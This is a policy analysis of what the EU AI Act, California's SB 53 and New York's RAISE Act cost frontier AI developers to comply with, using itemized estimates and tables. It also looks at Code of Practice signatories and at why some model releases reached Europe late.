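The AI Act has two tiers of duties for companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. The lower tier is mostly paperwork. The higher tier adds testing and security duties, but only for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A December 2023 estimate implies that compliance costs about €1 million for a model at that threshold. That is far less than the cost of reaching the frontier, but the estimate omits several expenses that could be larger.

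### What the Act requires

The developer of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation that regulators can request, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

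The developer of a model with systemic risk has four more duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

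The Act's wording is broad, and most of the detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. The table takes that detail from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The last column draws on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked twelve companies' published policies for nine elements.

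| Duty | Models | Detail in the Code | Did leading developers already do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, with the open-source exemption | A standard form, kept for ten years; answers to companies building on the model within 14 days | Partly; the form is new |
| Copyright policy | All | Obey websites' machine-readable opt-outs, don't bypass paywalls, handle complaints | Unclear; safety policies don't deal with it |
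| Summary of training data | All | None; the Commission supplies a template | Not in this form |
| Notice to the Commission | Systemic risk | None | No, but it is a small task |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Systemic risk | A framework with measurable risk levels; a report on each model by launch, updated at least every six months for the most capable | Mostly; the reports to a regulator are new |
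| Evaluation | Systemic risk | Qualified teams with at least 20 business days for most tests; independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Mostly, at least for internal tests |
| Incident reports | Systemic risk | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The deadlines are new |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic risk | Encrypt the model's parameters, vet staff, stage mock break-ins | Mostly |

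All four incumbents' policies contain all nine of METR's elements, which include testing schedules, protection of model parameters and conditions for halting a release. Amazon's policy has eight and xAI's has six. Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are not among the twelve companies. This standard seems to cost the leaders little because they already meet it.

The evidence for that has limits, though. A company that publishes a policy has only promised to do the work, and a company can test its models without publishing one. Small companies such as Magic and Cohere have policies too, so writing one evidently doesn't require a large company's budget. The leading developers also have changes to make. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, find that the Code's safety chapter mirrors the policies of developers like OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves less room for interpretation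 because it sets templates and timelines.

One exemption in the Code favors established developers. A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", provided it knows the reference model thoroughly. The Code presumes that a company knows its own models this well. An established developer can choose from its earlier models, while a newcomer with its first model would need full access to another company's. But the exemption doesn't cover a model that is materially more capable than its reference, so it mainly helps with smaller or cheaper versions.

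Other provisions favor newcomers. Small and mid-sized firms can give less detail in their reports and ask the Commission's AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The security measures don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, so a startup whose closed model trails the best open models is exempt from them.

The roughly 33 models that Epoch AI counted above the threshold in mid-2025 came from 12 developers, which is within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters meant to cover. Soder and Prović see a mismatch between the 33 models and the intended range, but that compares models with providers.

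### The Future Society's estimate

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance item by item. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published it shortly before the final round of negotiations on the Act.

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the estimate assumed that five extra employees would spend three months on internal evaluation, at a cost of about €362,500 in pay. Three were legal and operations staff earning €200,000 a year each, and two were researchers earning €424,906 each, the highest salary found in an Anthropic job posting. Outside evaluation added about €101,000. This covered ten days of experts' time at $3,000 a day, the hours of the employees who assist them, €30,000 in fees, and an allowance for a 10 percent chance of failing and having to repeat the evaluation. Documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for checking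 compliance) added €360,000.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Total investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

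Compliance costs 1.7 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, while the investment is 33 times as large, so compliance is close to a fixed cost. The middle row is the most relevant to the law as adopted, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally falls in the lower tier, which doesn't require a safety evaluation.

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a European Parliament draft that required testing and quality management for foundation models of every size. It called the draft the most "heavy-handed" version under consideration and treated its estimate as an upper bound. That label is not justified, because although the draft covered more models than the final law, the estimate includes only three items. It leaves out copyright, cybersecurity, incident reports and the updates that the Code later required every six months.

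The allowance for outside evaluation also looks low now. The Code requires every developer of a systemic-risk model to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If three outside experts spent 20 business days on each risk, at the same $3,000 a day, their fees would be $720,000 instead of $30,000. The total for a model at 10^25 FLOP would then roughly double, to €1.9 million, using The Future Society's 50 percent chance of a repeat at that size.

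The Future Society also had a position to defend, since it favors regulation and used the estimate to recommend binding rules stricter than those the negotiators were considering. Its choice of denominator helps its case, although several of its assumptions weaken it, such as the use of San Francisco salaries, which it says are two to three times European ones.

### A percentage of what?

The Future Society divided the compliance cost by a developer's total investment in a model, including the full purchase price of the chips. For GPT-4, it assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million, and assigned the whole amount to that model even though OpenAI could use the chips again. It reasoned that frontier developers often have to buy chips because cloud companies lack large enough clusters, but many startups rent them. In early 2025, the Commission, citing Epoch AI, estimated that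 training a model at the European threshold costs tens of millions of euros, compared with The Future Society's €234 million.

Staff costs are an even larger share of the estimated investment in smaller models. The Future Society assigned half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll, about €41 million, to models of every size. That is two-thirds of the total investment at 10^24 FLOP, though a small startup may never have had a payroll that large.

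The next table divides the same compliance costs by other totals. It uses The Future Society's exchange rate, at which €0.82 million is about $0.89 million. The $500 million and €30 million figures are illustrative.

| Compliance cost | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| €0.82 million (10^24 FLOP) | The Future Society's total investment, €61 million | 1.4% |
| €0.82 million | Its hardware and energy costs alone, €19 million | 4.3% |
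| €0.82 million | The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, at rental prices, $5.6 million | 16% |
| €0.82 million | A developer's whole spending on chips, staff and research, $500 million | 0.2% |
| €0.98 million (10^25 FLOP) | The Future Society's total investment, €234 million | 0.4% |
| €0.98 million | A rented training run, €30 million | 3.3% |

The same bill can therefore look like 0.2 percent or 16 percent. The right denominator depends on what the developer is deciding. A founder deciding whether to enter has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and computing as well as the final run, so the bill should be compared with the larger totals, minus whatever the chips will be worth afterwards. The $5.6 million figure leaves out nearly all the costs beyond the final run, and DeepSeek would not normally have owed most of the €0.82 million, because V3 was below the European threshold.

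On that basis, paperwork and testing are unlikely to keep many companies out. Even if The Future Society's estimate were ten times too low, the cost would be about €10 million. In the earlier example of 20 companies considering a $1 billion entry, a cost of that size has about a one-in-ten chance of deterring any of them.

A company that has already trained its model and is deciding whether to offer it in Europe should compare the cost of compliance with the profit it expects there, since the training money is already spent. A developer that expects €50 million from Europe won't be put off by a €1 million compliance bill. A foreign startup with a handful of European customers might be, and so might a lab that gives its models away. The direct cost of compliance is therefore more likely to stop a company from launching a model in Europe than to stop it from developing frontier models.

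### Figures that belong to other products

Most of the much larger percentages in circulation are for what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, meaning products used in sensitive areas such as healthcare or critical infrastructure. A separate chapter of the Act covers these systems, and its duties apply to a developer of a general-purpose model only if it also supplies a high-risk system.

The cost of complying with the Act's rules for high-risk systems can be confused with the cost of complying with its rules for general-purpose models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article about the Code of Practice, quotes an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that. The article says this is for a high-risk system, but a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of the Code. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives costs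 of up to €400,000 and an overhead of up to 17 percent for "AI systems and models" together. Both figures seem to come from 2021 estimates for high-risk systems, made before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. The paper also cites fines of up to 7 percent of global revenue, but those are for banned practices.

The Future Society's estimate, the best-itemized one for frontier models, partly shares this problem. Its €360,000 for documentation and quality management, which is 44 percent of the total at 10^24 FLOP, comes from the Commission's 2021 assessment of high-risk systems. The Future Society argued that general-purpose models are more complex but that the draft's requirements for them were looser, so the two differences would roughly cancel out.

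Industry-wide totals are no more useful here. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, but that figure covers the whole Act and everyone subject to it. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market think tanks, relies on former central banker Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi argued that large foreign firms can absorb the cost of Europe's roughly 100 technology laws while young companies may stay away. He also found that 40 of 147 European startups worth over $1 billion had moved abroad. His count covers 2008 to 2021, so the AI Act can't have caused those moves. When he spoke about the Act itself a year later, he warned mainly about the next phase and high-risk systems, according to Bertelsmann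 Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*.

The Commission's later figures estimate savings from changing its rules, so they are hard to convert into a cost per developer. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) expected a package of amendments to many digital laws to save businesses up to €1.3 billion a year. Eunews reports that simpler technical documentation for small and mid-sized companies should account for at least €225 million. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. The Code has no cost estimate, and *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* quotes only the Code's statement that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources."

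### Delay, copyright and legal doubt

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that the rules are expensive, because the worst costs never appear in a compliance budget. Delay is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose a model will earn €600 million in profit, spread evenly over a year, and a fifth of it comes from Europe. Each month of delay in Europe then costs €10 million, about ten times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model at the threshold. If the developer delays the release everywhere until the model is ready for Europe, each month costs €50 million.

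It is less clear how much delay the Code adds. It allows at least 20 business days for most tests, and a developer must settle its safety framework at least two weeks before launch, but these periods can overlap each other and the last stages of training. The developer's report on the model is due by launch day, though the AI Office can allow 15 more days if the company acts in good faith and submits an interim version. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared already set out when testing happens, typically including a round before release. The extra delay for those companies is probably well under a month. A newcomer without a testing team could lose more time, especially if it also had to search for outside evaluators.

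The copyright duties might cost more than all the testing, because they can affect a model's training data. Under the Code, a developer's web crawlers must obey opt-outs and avoid sites that authorities have listed as persistent infringers. Incumbents collected much of their data before publishers began to block crawlers widely, and they can afford licenses for more. A startup assembling its first dataset today has less free data available. The duties could plausibly protect established companies, and they have no open-source exemption, but no one has measured their cost. Part of the burden would also exist without the AI Act, since a 2019 EU directive already let rights holders reserve their work. Because copyright duties protect authors and publishers, finding that they were the main barrier in Europe would be evidence about the AI Act, but not about safety rules.

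Legal doubt affects every developer that sells in Europe. In its early-2025 guidance, the European Commission promised "further clarifications" on several basic points, including what counts as a general-purpose model and when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties. It later settled the second point largely in newcomers' favor. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that fine-tune a model become its provider only in exceptional cases. That matters to startups that enter the market by adapting an open model instead of training their own.

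Following the Code doesn't remove the doubt. Under the Commission's guidance, a developer that follows it isn't presumed to comply with the law, although the Commission may count this in the developer's favor when setting a fine. Soder and Prović add that a developer can follow the copyright chapter and still lose a copyright case. For a company small enough to face the flat €15 million maximum, a hypothetical 10 percent chance of that fine would have an expected cost of €1.5 million, more than The Future Society's entire estimate at the threshold. Regulators rarely start with the maximum, but until the first decisions appear, a small company's investors may have little besides such guesses for judging the risk.

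Meta, an incumbent, made the best-known complaint about uncertainty. It refused to sign the Code, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it said go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Mistral, which has far fewer lawyers, signed, but it may simply have judged that signing was the safer course, so its decision doesn't show that uncertainty is little burden to it. Because Meta is an incumbent, its objection is weak evidence that the burden falls mainly on newcomers. The Commission's own consultations on its digital laws are better evidence that the problem is real, since businesses and others repeatedly said that they often needed clearer guidance more than different rules.

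## What do California's and New York's rules cost a developer?

A large developer with no safety policy would probably spend about $1 million on staff time in the first year to comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, plus a New York fee of unknown size. That figure is rough because there appears to be no official estimate of developers' costs for either law. A developer that already publishes safety documents would spend perhaps half as much, and a frontier startup with revenue below $500 million would spend far less.

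### What did people predict about SB 1047?

The loudest claims about cost in California concerned SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, insisted that it would not affect startups. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), an open letter to two well-known startup investors, Wiener wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and that the large labs had already promised to do the safety testing it required.

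A month later a16z (2024), Andreessen's firm, replied that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups routinely spent more than that on training. It cited several startups it had funded, each of which had raised well over $100 million. But a startup that raises $150 million and spends 60 percent of it on computing spends only $90 million across all its models, so the bill would not have covered any of them.

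Wiener also overstated the case. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a startup that spent $100 million on one model would have had the same duties as Google. Few startups spend that much, but those that do are the most likely to challenge the leading developers.

Critics also expected the bill to cover more companies over time. The most common objection to the original threshold of 10^26 FLOP was that computing would get cheaper until ordinary models passed it, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Wiener then added a second test, a training cost of more than $100 million, and a model had to meet both to be covered. As computing gets cheaper, a model needs more of it to meet the cost test. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $80 million. If the price halves, more developers can afford 10^26 FLOP, but the amount that costs $100 million rises from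 1.25 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. On this point at least, Midha was wrong to say, in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, that the new test had "the same fundamental flaws" as the old one. A better objection, made in R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, is that it isn't always clear what a training run costs.

The rules on fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a new purpose) caused more confusion. An early draft counted a model as hazardous even if the danger "would not manifest but for fine tuning", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, objected that developers would be held responsible for outsiders who in effect jailbroke their models. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's association, objected similarly to a later version.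 Such responsibility would have been hardest on developers of open-weight models, who can't control how others use them. Opponents feared that Meta would stop releasing these models, leaving nothing for startups that couldn't afford to build their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Wiener promised that developers would not be liable for open models that others had fine-tuned substantially.

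By August 2024 the bill also covered any model that a company made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. a16z noted that at least three models already exceeded this figure and predicted that the number covered would at least triple within a year. But a16z counted the compute used to train those models from scratch, while the bill counted only the compute used for fine-tuning. To be covered this way, a startup would have had to use more compute for fine-tuning than OpenAI is usually thought to have used to train GPT-4. a16z also argued that the bill's separate provisions on "derivatives" had no threshold and would apply to anyone who made any change to a covered model.

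a16z was on firmer ground about lawyers. The draft it was answering would have required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, though legislators dropped the perjury provision later in August. a16z argued that big companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. This is the fixed-cost argument for entrenchment, but a16z put no figure on the legal bills. On the other side, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserts that compliance with frontier rules would cost a small fraction of development, also without a calculation.

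### What does SB 53 require?

SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. They dropped the requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee had proposed the revenue threshold that July to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

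California's *SB 53* (2025) requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The basic report has seven items, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A competent employee could write it in a day. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and it must not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

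Several other duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year:

- They must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, follow it, and review it every year.
- Their transparency reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.
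- They must give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

The $1 million penalty also applies only to large developers, though employees can still sue smaller developers for retaliation.

### How much staff time would that take?

The next table gives estimated first-year hours for three kinds of frontier developer, each releasing four models a year. The hours are assumptions, not measurements. Each hour costs $250, or about $500,000 a year for a full-time employee, slightly more than the highest salary The Future Society used in its European estimate.

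| Duty | Assumption | Large, starting from nothing | Large, already publishes a framework and model reports | Revenue below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 80 hours for each of ten topics, plus 400 for review; 300 to adapt an existing one | 1,200 | 300 | 0 |
| Transparency reports | 160 hours each with risk summaries, 40 if the developer already writes them, 10 for the basic version | 640 | 160 | 40 |
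| Summaries of risk from internal use | 60 hours a quarter | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Incident reports | 200 hours to set up a procedure, 100 for one incident | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Whistleblower duties | 200 hours to set up the channel, 160 to run it; only notices and contract checks for the smaller developer | 360 | 360 | 40 |
| Checking conduct and public statements against the law and the framework | Half of one employee's time, a quarter, or 100 hours | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
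| **Total hours** | | **3,740** | **1,860** | **480** |
| **Cost** | $250 an hour | **$935,000** | **$465,000** | **$120,000** |

Including incident reports probably overstates a typical developer's costs. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and a typical developer may go years without one.

Costs in the middle column are lower because leading developers already do much of the work. The California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Under SB 53, developers can also use a system card, the technical report that many of them publish with a new model, as a transparency report. A large newcomer without these documents would therefore pay about $470,000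 more than an incumbent in the first year. This disadvantage is only about 0.1 percent of $500 million in revenue.

The full $935,000 is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold. A startup's annual compliance bill would rise by about $815,000 when it crossed the threshold, too little to justify turning customers away. If each later year took two-thirds as many hours as the first, five years of compliance would cost a large developer about $3.4 million. In the example of 20 companies considering a $1 billion entry into the market, that cost would have about a one-in-thirty chance of deterring even one of them. Most startups would not have to pay it until they had grown.

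SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is close to the first-year compliance cost for a large newcomer. A company might choose to pay one penalty instead of doing the work, but a developer that skipped several reports could owe several million dollars. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. SB 53 has no such grace period, but it does tie the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation.

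Safety testing could cost more than the paperwork. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires a particular test, but a large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow that description. The Future Society estimated that internal and outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost about €1.05 million ($1.1 million). If a newcomer tested all four of its models that thoroughly only because of SB 53, its first-year cost would rise to about $5.3 million, or 1.1 percent of revenue at the $500 million threshold. It could reduce that cost by committing to less testing, but the law would then do less to improve safety.

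A company near SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP may also have to pay for advice on whether the law applies to it. The law counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that such thresholds raise, including whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data or to redo work after a failed training run. An incumbent whose models are far above the threshold doesn't need to answer them.

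### How much does New York add?

The amended RAISE Act copies most of SB 53, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two texts as nearly identical. The amended act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version New York's legislature originally passed.

New York mainly adds faster incident reporting and registration. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has happened, so it needs staff who can decide quickly, including at weekends. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other details change. A private company must list everyone who has held at least 5 percent of it in the past five years. Compiling that list may take a startup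 with several rounds of investors longer than it would take Google, whose publicly traded parent has to name only holders of 50 percent or more.

If the faster incident reports take 150 extra hours a year, registration takes 60, and following New York's regulations and filing documents twice takes 140, New York's law would add 350 hours, or $87,500. That is about 9 percent more than the large newcomer would spend on California's law alone, and it brings the total for both laws to 4,090 hours and about $1.02 million. Everything in the table except the whistleblower duties would count toward both laws, so about 90 percent of the Californian work would also serve New York. Much of the same work would help a developer comply with Europe's Code of Practice.

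New York charges each large developer a share of what the Department of Financial Services spends on the program, and this fee could easily exceed the cost of that extra work. California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff to carry out an earlier version of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). If New York's program cost the same and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000, which would burden the smallest of them most. If the department divided the cost in proportion to revenue, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would pay almost nothing.

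New York's department can also write regulations, which makes the state's future costs harder to predict than California's. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### What do the official analyses cover?

The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated SB 53's cost to the state, but not to developers. It put the Justice Department's spending at $1.1 million in the first year and reported another $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It could not estimate the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules, but noted that running a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour. These figures are out of date because they are based on a July 2025 version of the bill, which still included audits and sent incident reports to the attorney general instead of the Office of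 Emergency Services.

The privacy committee's much longer analysis, from September 2025, doesn't estimate developers' costs either. The lack of estimates may have ordinary explanations. An appropriations committee's job is to watch public money. California sometimes estimates businesses' costs when it writes regulations, as it did under its consumer privacy law, but most of SB 53's duties are in the statute itself and didn't need separate regulations.

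### Do official estimates run too low?

The privacy regulations provide the best-known test of California's official figures. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours companies would need to comply with three new rules. Two were Californian. One required companies to assess the privacy risks of how they use personal data, and the other let consumers opt out of automated decisions. The third was a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced AI models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

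| Rule, first year | Official hours | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessment | 120 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–640 | 480–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that official sources seem to underestimate costs systematically. The estimates for later years support this best. California expected the risk assessment to take 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, while ChatGPT's estimate was 40 to 150 hours and the other two models' estimates were 150 to 240. Officials may pay too little attention to the work of keeping documents up to date.

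The first-year results are more mixed. ChatGPT's range for the risk assessment includes the official figure, and its estimate for the federal rule is below the official one. Nobody compared the answers with the hours companies actually worked. The chatbots may also have been trained on largely the same public complaints about red tape, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three experienced compliance officers.

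Official figures do have serious problems. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for the US Congress, found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The federal figure of 333 hours is uncertain because it depends on how many companies are counted. The Commerce Department expected a total of 5,000 hours a year from "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided by 15. Dividing by five would give 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

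SB 53 has no official cost estimate that these figures could correct. The privacy rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, many of them with little experience of such work, and the state assumed an average wage of $56.40 an hour for the risk assessment. SB 53, by contrast, applies to a handful of companies with highly paid specialists, and several of these companies already write the documents it requires. The federal reporting rule is a closer match because it was aimed at frontier developers, but it didn't require them to publish a safety framework or set up a whistleblower channel.

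The largest gap Rinehart found for the privacy risk assessment was 580 hours against 120. Even if the $935,000 estimate for a large newcomer under SB 53 were too low by the same factor, the cost would be about $4.5 million, less than 1 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

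## Have the rules in force changed who launches models, and where?

The evidence is early, but so far the rules have done very little to change who launches models and where. Developers have delayed or withheld dozens of model releases in Europe, but mostly because of privacy law. Regulators have aimed their first moves to enforce safety rules mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, not at newcomers.

### Who signed Europe's Code of Practice?

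In early September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The table groups them by type and also includes the frontier developers that did not sign in full.

| Type of company | Position on the Code | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Incumbents' backers | Signed | Amazon (also an entrant), Microsoft |
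| Entrant startup | Signed | Mistral |
| Other large companies | Signed | Fastweb, IBM, ServiceNow |
| Smaller companies | Signed | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, WRITER |
| Entrant startup | Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Incumbent | Refused | Meta |
| Chinese entrants | Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai |

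Twelve of the 21 signatories are smaller companies, but that doesn't show that newcomers can afford to meet the safety duties, because the safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. In mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified none of the twelve as having a model above the compute threshold.

Among the entrants, Mistral and Amazon accepted the whole Code. xAI, the only American startup in the group, accepted the safety chapter but said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it singled out the copyright provisions. So it objected to the parts that have least to do with safety. The Chinese developers' decision not to sign is harder to interpret, because a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and may choose another way of doing so.

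The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM were among them and remain, so the companies that dropped off were less prominent. Some may have found the Code too burdensome, but others may have realized that they didn't develop general-purpose models and so didn't need it.

### Which models reached Europe late, and why?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven percent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and for Britain the figure was 7 percent. The study counts 68 such cases across the EU and Britain.

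GovAI's researchers judged from public sources that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity or missing language support. Data protection law was the biggest regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

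Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes that companies themselves commonly blame slow rollouts in Europe on the AI Act as well as privacy law and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. But companies have reason to blame whichever law they most want changed.

The table gives some of the best-known cases, including two from outside the study's four companies.

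| Product | What happened | Main reason | Type of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US and Britain | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information | Privacy |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | The web app came to the EU 71 days late in 2024, though software developers had access from the start | The AI Act was not yet in force | Not a frontier safety law |
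| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused the European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | The Irish regulator objected to training on Facebook and Instagram posts | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | The license excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta complained of unpredictable regulation, chiefly over data protection | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Came to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act | Competition |
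| DeepSeek's chatbot | Italy's data protection authority ordered a block in January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italians' personal data | Privacy |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic pulled both in June 2026 | US export controls | US national security |

None of these cases involved a safety duty under the AI Act, and copyright was not the deciding issue in any of them. European law did not cause the most recent one, and GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now restrict European access more than regulation does.

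Comparing the EU with Britain helps to separate the effects of privacy law from those of the AI Act. Britain has the GDPR's rules but not the AI Act's, so its delays fit the privacy explanation. The Act's duties covered only the last ten months of the eight-year study, so they are unlikely to explain most of the EU's higher rate of delays. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher privacy enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how privacy law applies to language models.

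Delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, when the AI Act's duties already applied, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in either market. This is encouraging, but it could be chance. If they made 20 releases in those months, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no delays even if the delay rate had stayed at 11 percent.

The study has two larger gaps. It ends before the Commission could impose fines, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers. The study also excludes entrants, so it can't show whether they withhold more models than incumbents do. Of the four companies it covers, Meta had the highest share of releases delayed or withheld in the EU, at about 26 percent.

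Outside those four, the Chinese technology company Tencent has released several open-weight models under licenses that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Tencent gave no reason. The AI Act can't easily explain the exclusion of Britain, but privacy law could explain all three exclusions, since each place has strict privacy laws.

Italy's action against DeepSeek is the clearest case of a European regulator shutting out an entrant. The Italian authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority found this wholly inadequate and, on January 30, 2025, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had disappeared from the Apple and Google stores in Italy the day before. OpenAI and Google kept offering their chatbots there, so they probably gained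 a little.

But the same authority had forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI changed how it informed users and let them object to training on their data. An incumbent with good lawyers could solve the problem quickly. DeepSeek might have done the same, but it disputed the authority's jurisdiction instead. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's model, so the order restricted only the company's own service.

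### What has the AI Office done with its new powers?

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model in the EU, and fine the developer. It can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

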